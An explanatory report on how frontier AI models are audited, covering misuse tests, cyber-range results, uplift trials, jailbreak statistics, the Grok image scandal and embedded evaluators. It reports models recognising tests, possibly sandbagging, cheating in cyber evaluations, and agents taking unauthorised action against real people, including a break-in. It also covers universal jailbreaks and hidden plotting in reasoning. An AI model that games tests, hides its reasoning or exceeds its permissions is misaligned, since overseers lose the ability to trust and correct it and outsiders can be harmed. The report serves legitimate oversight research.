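The auditor starts with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI model, what they want, what skills and tools they already have, and which step of their plan the AI model could make easier. The description needs to be specific enough to test, such as "a lone fraudster with poor English who wants bank customers' passwords" rather than "criminals might use it for fraud". The lone fraudster may need help with writing, while a professional gang already has writers and may want to run thousands of conversations at once, so the auditor would need different tests for the two.

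Auditors next choose tasks that stand in for the harmful plan. The tasks have to be safe to run, with results that someone can check. They should also be new to the model, because a model that saw the solution in training may be repeating it. OpenAI worried about this with a test of attacks on software, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

Tasks of varying difficulty let the auditor see where the model stops succeeding. The outside evaluator Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that this OpenAI model solved 63% of its easy challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real systems, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 14%, 15%, 17% and zero. The unsolved elite tasks are useful because they leave room to measure the next model. GPT-6 Astra did better on the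 hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels seem to be only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability by giving it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough computing time and several tries. The number of tries can decide the result. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A tester who ran the model only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail.

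To measure uplift, the auditor also needs a comparison group that attempts the tasks without the model. The result depends heavily on which other tools this group may use. If its members have only a search engine, the test measures what AI adds. If they have a rival company's chatbot, it measures what this particular release adds, which may be almost nothing even when both chatbots are dangerous. A company deciding whether to release a model therefore has a reason to prefer the second comparison.

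The auditor then decides whether to test with the safeguards on or off. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, while testing with them off shows what someone could get after evading or removing them. Testing with safeguards off matters more for a model with downloadable weights, since users can remove them.

The auditor should decide before the test what result would count as a finding. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, sets a threshold for "Critical" cyber ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. This definition is more specific than "dangerous", though people can still disagree about which targets count as hardened.

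### Capability on a simulated network

AISI's test of two OpenAI models in December 2026 closely resembles the second half of that threshold. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, which took place on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, as it had on earlier ranges.

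AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain control of the research division's Windows computers, and it received no further guidance. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the number of runs.

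| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which rules out a success rate much below 78% at 95% confidence but doesn't prove that it would always succeed.

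Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security staff watching for intruders, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

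The router mistake weakens the result but probably doesn't explain it, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Real networks also contain such mistakes. In other ways the test may have understated the danger, since AISI noted that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guiding it could improve the results.

The test is strong evidence that these models can break into a fairly well-protected small network on their own. It is weaker evidence about large companies, most of which rely on cloud services that the range did not include. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI also warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards used in the public products.

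### Uplift in a laboratory

The largest published trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a much less dramatic result. Its threat model was a beginner with a laboratory and no expert to ask. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

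Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and common in research. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the separate classifiers that normally screen for dangerous biology, so the trial measured uplift rather than the strength of the safeguards.

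The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

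Other parts of the data point towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis carries less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

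The trial also showed that people can get much less help from a model than it could provide. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would have struggled to notice.

A company couldn't use this trial to show that a model released in December 2026 is safe. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the steps into one project. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised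 publication, though neither had authority over the design.

After the trial ended, the team also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the materials they had supplied made the original target too hard. They did not yet know which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new target to favour either one.

### Willingness to help

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misuse and other faults. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their findings on 27 August.

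Anthropic and OpenAI ran their joint tests through the developer interfaces, with some safety filters relaxed. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* explains that the companies wanted to learn what the models might do if given the opportunity, not to recreate ordinary use. The results are therefore better evidence about the models' own refusal training than about the finished products.

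GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive with clearly harmful requests than Anthropic's researchers had expected. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that both models and o4-mini cooperated more often than o3, and mentions detailed instructions for making drugs. However, VentureBeat lists o4-mini, o3 and Claude 4 among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse.

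Both accounts of o4-mini can be right, because complying with a plain request and complying with a jailbreak are different failures. An auditor who measures only one may rank the models wrongly on the other. How often a model complies is also different from how accurate its answers are. A model that readily gives wrong instructions may be less useful to a criminal than one that usually refuses but gives correct instructions when it complies.

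The two companies compete, so each had a stake in the result. The tests also soon became outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and said it resisted misuse substantially better than its predecessors.

### Counting Grok's images

Some misuse happens in public, where an auditor can count it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok replied with the pictures from its public account on X.

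*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for the nonprofit AI Forensics, was the first of three outside counts. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content, and had a Google model label them. People in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and about four fifths of those people appeared to be women. A hand check of 100 images confirmed these proportions. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud did not extrapolate beyond the sample.

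In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used figures from an analytics company to show that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of these images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. Applied to all 4.4 million images, that share gives about 1.8 million.

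The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The centre applied these proportions to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,338 of children.

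Because the random sample is so large, chance adds an uncertainty of only about 30,000 either way to the estimate of 3 million. The figure for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Labelling mistakes could matter more. If the software wrongly flagged 1 image in 1,000 as a sexualised picture of a child, that would account for 20 of the 101. Hand checks are therefore most important for the rarest categories.

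The totals of 1.8 million and 3 million differ at least partly because the definitions behind them differ. The Times counted only women, while the centre included men and children and classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither definition depends on whether the person was real or had consented, so neither total is an exact count of victims. Even the lower total shows that Grok's safeguards failed on a huge scale.

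*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account admitted to "lapses in safeguards" within days. On 8 January X limited image generation on the account to paying users. The following week X said that the account could no longer be used to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the earlier measurement for 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%.

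A repeat measurement like this is one of the best ways to check whether a fix worked, but this one covered only X. AI Forensics and the magazine Wired found that Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images. Those images were private, so outsiders could not count them. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked work by the research group AlgorithmWatch on the wider problem of such images on the platform.

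Regulators similarly struggled with the boundary between the social network and the chatbot. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X. It did not include xAI because British law limited what Ofcom could do about illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026). Ofcom could ask whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the network. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governments in other countries, including India, Malaysia and the United States, also opened inquiries.

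### How little a clean result rules out

Grok's failures were so common that any reasonable sample would have revealed them. Most safeguard tests are meant to find rarer failures, and the company hopes the testers find none.

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. With any higher failure rate, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the safeguards fail in no more than about 1% of attempts.

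If a test can only rule out failure rates above 1%, there could still be 10,000 failures in a million attempts. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts. An auditor who wants to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Software can easily generate that many prompts, but thousands of variations on the same few ideas are not independent, and they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would.

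As with Kaur's calculation, the limit applies only if the test resembles real use. The test may resemble the behavior of careless users who type a harmful request and give up when the model refuses, but not that of adaptive attackers, who learn from each refusal, change their approach and tell others what worked.

For example, if 1 in every 10,000 possible approaches gets past a model's safeguards, a tester who tries 300 at random has a 97% chance of finding none that work. An attacker whose software tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The attacker can then reuse or publish it, and the safeguards' failure rate against everyone who copies it may be close to 100% until the company notices. The tester's 1% upper limit on the failure rate was correct for random attempts, but it didn't predict the failure rate once an attacker had found an approach that worked.

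Determined attackers are a realistic concern. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work across many different harmful requests. For determined attackers, an audit should therefore report how much time, skill and money the testers needed to find their first working method, or how much they used without finding one, because a failure rate alone does not show this.

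### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester didn't bring it out. Standard tests cap how much computing an AI agent may use. AISI found in 2026 that agents solve harder tasks when testers raise the cap, and that the apparent pace of progress also changes. An auditor on a small budget may therefore report in good faith that a model can't do something, even though a patient criminal could get the model to do it.

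The model itself may also deliberately underperform in a test, which is called sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. To sandbag, a model would first have to recognise that it is being tested, and there is evidence that models can. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed testing environment. Despite the precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

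This experiment doesn't show that the agent behaved differently because of what it had learned. But if a model does change its behaviour when it recognises a test, it will probably refuse more harmful requests or do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, and either change would make the result look more reassuring than it should. The hiring tests in which models named the purpose of the exercise suggest that prompts alone can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

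Alarming results can also be wrong. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut may get credit for an ability it doesn't have. The auditor can usually investigate this by reading the step-by-step record of what the model did, then closing the shortcut and rerunning the test. But if a model never showed an ability, the record may contain no sign of it.

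More realistic tests with fewer restrictions would help with both weak elicitation and test recognition, but they also risk letting models act against people outside the test. AISI deliberately tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation of this kind in 2026. In October the institute described changes to the security of its tests and said some of the work was unfinished.

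## How much an auditor needs to see

Anyone with a ChatGPT account can read what the model writes. An OpenAI engineer can also read its unedited reasoning, inspect its weights and activations, search its training data and ask a colleague why a filter lets certain requests through. Most disputes about access concern how much of this additional information an outside auditor should get.

### Kinds of access

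| Access | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Public product | Use the model as a customer does, with all its filters |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of prompts automatically and change some settings |
| Version without safeguards | Measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Internal values | Read or alter the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and sometimes retrain it |
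| Training data and records | Check what the model learned from, and test versions saved during training |
| Documents and staff | Compare the company's claims with its files, and question the people responsible |

With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs, as with the public product or the ordinary API. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's internal numerical values. Grey-box access falls between the two, such as an API that also shows the probability the model assigned to each word. Access to a version without safeguards is still black-box if the auditor can only send prompts and read the responses.

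OpenAI gave METR (2026) access of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR could query both the finished model and a "railfree" version through an API, and could read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) instead received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined the two approaches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

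An auditor can have one kind of access in the table without having those listed above it. For example, a university team that downloads an open-weight model can study all its weights but may learn nothing about the training data, and an auditor who interviews a company's staff may never see the weights. The term "deep access" is therefore vague, and readers of an audit need to know exactly which kinds of access the auditor had.

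### The argument against black-box audits

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

1. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, so good answers in a test are weak evidence about the rest.
2. Outputs can mislead. A model may give the right answer for a bad reason, or do well only because its training included similar tests.
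3. Auditors who can work with internal values find more. They can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, look for signs of what the model has learned, and retrain it briefly to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.
4. Some faults lie in the training data or the company's procedures, and no question to the model will reveal them.
5. Companies can protect their secrets while giving this access, for example by having auditors work on company premises.
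6. A rigorous audit therefore needs access to the model's internal values and to information about how the company built and uses it.

The point about untried inputs is hard to dispute, since even 300 clean attempts rule out only failure rates above about 1%. But whether the conclusion holds depends on what the company has claimed, because untried inputs matter more for some claims than for others. To check whether a model invites fewer women than men to interview, an auditor needs two averages, which a good sample of answers provides. But an auditor can't rely on an average to find out whether the model would ever help build a weapon.

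*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a language model and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. There were too few teams to tell how much each kind of access contributed.

### Can queries and computing power replace access?

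Goyal, Cen and Ho asked whether an auditor without deep access to a model could compensate with more queries or more computing power. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to stand in for the auditor. They varied how far into the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many adjustable parameters it had, their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different data and random starting points. If a probe with shallow access and many queries did as well as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor could substitute queries for access.

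| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to work out | How far apart a model's average decisions are for two groups | Whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different query | Whether a model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
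| Data the probe could use | Between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 queries for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each language model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and probe size | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness task was to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap. The classifiers took five numbers as input, one representing group membership, and returned yes or no. The researchers trained them on artificial data and pushed some towards small gaps and others towards large ones. They used 1,155 classifiers to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it.

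Enlarging the probe cut the average error of its estimates by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. Adding queries cut the error by 4 to 10 points for all but the smallest probes. Giving the probe access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap being estimated is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information an auditor needs.

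An auditor who simply compared selection rates after 100 queries, 50 for each group, would face a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. Real bias audits can use far more queries. Gao, Jiang and Yan sent each of their hiring models 24,024 pairs of candidates, which brings the standard error below half a percentage point. At that scale, internal access could hardly improve the estimate. Neither internal access nor more queries would settle whether the CVs resembled those of real applicants.

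The manipulation task simulated a developer cheating during an audit. The researchers replaced a classifier's answer to one query with its answer to a similar query, chosen so that the decision flipped but the confidence stayed about the same. They scored each probe by the probability that it would rate a random fake answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

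A probe given only the yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the classifier's raw score, which reflects its confidence, raised the average by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With all of these, the average was still only about 0.69, but it includes probes trained on very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

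These figures depend on how the developer cheats. When the researchers skipped the step that matched the classifier's confidence, a probe could catch nearly every fake from the raw score alone. Even an auditor with shallow access might therefore catch a clumsy cheat. A more skilled developer might also falsify the internal values, and Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and many samples to detect this.

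The lie task used an existing collection of replies in which four open-weight models judged simple statements true or false. Some instructions told the models to be truthful, and others told them to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
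| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving a probe access to one layer inside the model improved its score slightly more than giving it thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Probes that used only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about auditor access that suits one model may not suit another.

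The probes did much worse on kinds of lies missing from their training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. One new kind of lie came from models that changed their normal answer under pressure, and there the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra transcripts made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average, possibly because the probes learned the quirks of the lies in their training data. A lie detector that does well in a company's demonstration could therefore fail on the lies an auditor most needs to catch.

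### What toy models can show

Small artificial classifiers are useful because researchers can calculate each one's actual gap and know which answers are fake, so they can measure exactly how wrong the simulated auditor is. They can also train thousands of these classifiers, which nobody can do with frontier models.

But a classifier with five inputs and three small hidden layers has little in common with a chatbot. The finding that outputs are enough to estimate a gap between averages should hold for larger models too, because the gap is defined by the outputs. Tests on such a small classifier can't show how many queries an auditor would need to find stereotypes in a chatbot's stories, or what a frontier model's internal layers would reveal. The lie task used real language models, but only on one narrow kind of lie and with ready-made transcripts.

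Other methods might also make better use of the same access. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. When extra access didn't help, the probes may have failed to exploit it.

The study nevertheless narrows the argument for deep access. It most clearly supports the claim that outputs can mislead, since no number of yes-or-no answers exposed the cheating developer. But an auditor who can make plenty of queries may not need to see inside the model to check a numerical claim about bias. The experiment didn't cover misuse, for which auditors often most need a version of the model without safeguards. It also didn't cover documents, training data or staff, so it can't test the claim that some faults are visible only in the company's own records.

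### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's access affects how far readers can trust the audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this degree of trust.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What readers must still take on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with some non-public information | Much of what the company tells the auditor | Yes, the best practice at the start of 2026 |
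| AAL-2 | The company as a whole, with more non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | That the company has not set out to deceive the auditor | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Very little | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. A high assurance level doesn't mean a good result, since an auditor could report with AAL-2 confidence that a company's safeguards fail.

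Only AAL-4 rules out serious deception, and nobody can offer it yet because the auditor would have to establish that the tested model is the one the company runs, that the logs are complete, and that no important system is missing from the list. Goyal and colleagues' probes often missed fake answers from tiny classifiers even with access to every layer, and a frontier company has many more places to hide something.

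Some obstacles concern confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise information that the company won't show to any outsider, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. Brundage and colleagues also want audit results to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An AAL-2 report on last month's safeguards might deserve little confidence after a major update.

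### The case for working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI company, usually in its offices, with access close to that of its staff. This is probably the most practical way to get from AAL-1 to AAL-2, but no outside evaluator had done it at a frontier AI company when Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before launch. Such a test comes too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in the paper's conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time,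 but the timeline of the break-in supports that conclusion.

A finished model also may not show how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's model o3, whose reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test 2% of the time at first and more than 20% of the time after further training. Plotting against a user's wishes may also appear partway through training and then vanish from the written reasoning, either because the model has stopped plotting or because it has learned to phrase its reasoning innocently. An auditor who sees only the final version can't tell which happened, but has a better chance if they can also test versions saved during training.

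Auditors who work on site can also follow up more easily. They can ask an engineer what a strange log entry means, request a missing file, and compare written procedures with what staff do. Other industries have long relied on on-site oversight. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and US banking supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest banks.

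### Security, legal risk and cost

Companies' most obvious worry is that evaluators will learn their secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working in a company's office will learn more than those using an API, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. To limit this, they suggest company laptops, separate workspaces, activity logs, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also point out that remote access has its own risks, because an attacker who breaks into an evaluator's network could steal the credentials and perhaps, eventually, the model's weights.

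That comparison is persuasive for anything a person could copy, but less so for know-how, because a search at the door can't detect an idea about how to train a model. But employees take the same ideas to rivals, often without any waiting period, so evaluators bound by a strict contract may be a smaller risk.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could similarly end up in court. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would give the public no assurance. But while assessments remain voluntary, companies that invite evaluators take on a risk that their competitors can avoid.

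The work also takes time on both sides. The company has to vet the evaluators, equip them and make staff available, much as it would for new employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a single contact person to reduce this burden, and they expect the benefits to outweigh it. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what prevention might be worth, since OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

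The shortage of evaluators seems more worrying than the cost to companies. Few organisations can do this work, and those that send a team to one company have fewer people to test other companies' models. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of outsiders with more independence but less access. A healthy system would need both, because people who have never worked at a company are the most likely to notice when its embedded evaluators have grown too friendly with it.

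### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before an evaluation. Their paper focuses on the risks of AI that companies use internally, so their answer on scope leaves out bias and most misuse by customers.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Monitoring of AI agents, security controls on agents, model alignment | All three at least |
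| How will they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long will they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
| When will they come? | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | If they can't stay continuously, on a schedule and after major events |
| What terms will apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed before work begins |
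| What will the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if those fail |

"Alignment" in the first row means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The answer on access also covers requests that nobody foresaw. Evaluators should get whatever else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. This is useful because an evaluator who follows a surprising lead will almost always need something that wasn't on the original list.

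The timing of an audit can bias its results. A company that chooses when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects a good report, and one that knows the date can tidy its files beforehand. Nuclear and food inspectors deal with this by arriving unannounced. That is difficult at an AI company, where evaluators may need vetting and special equipment before they get access. A permanent team would avoid the problem, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer it. They also recommend that the team's colleagues outside the company review its findings, in case familiarity with the company has made the team more lenient.

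### Four arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have so far tried only parts of this design.

| Where and when | Who and how long | Subject | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal AI agents | One person and a narrow scope |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, six days | The agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in | No queries to the main model involved |
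| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR staff | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic could redact evidence |
| OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 | Four organisations, including six Apollo staff for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks | Mainly alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

After the March pilot, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses the METR employee had found, and that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that an auditor working inside a company can find faults that outsiders would miss, but one person examined only part of Anthropic's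 monitoring, so the findings are weak evidence about the monitoring as a whole.

The Hugging Face investigation began after the break-in had done its damage. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that they could clear up questions and address gaps in earlier drafts of their report. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation covered only seven questions, which the parties had agreed in advance, and was the sole external investigation of the break-in.

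The investigators read records of what the agents had written and done, but couldn't query the main model or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The records were so long that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators concluded that one of the models' main motives was to understand how the test would score them. An outsider with only API access could hardly have learned this. But without access to the model, the investigators couldn't change the circumstances and see whether it would do the same again, so the conclusion rests on their reading of the records.

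After the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team desks, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The October arrangement with METR provided much of this. It involved six people instead of one and gave them access similar to an employee's, although Anthropic later redacted much of the evidence from their report. Of the four arrangements, it comes closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

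### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei with a pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first partners.

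Under the main terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. On paper this covers nearly every kind of access an auditor could want, but "some" lets OpenAI decide much of what assessors see.

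The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo will check four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it or its successors: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

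METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

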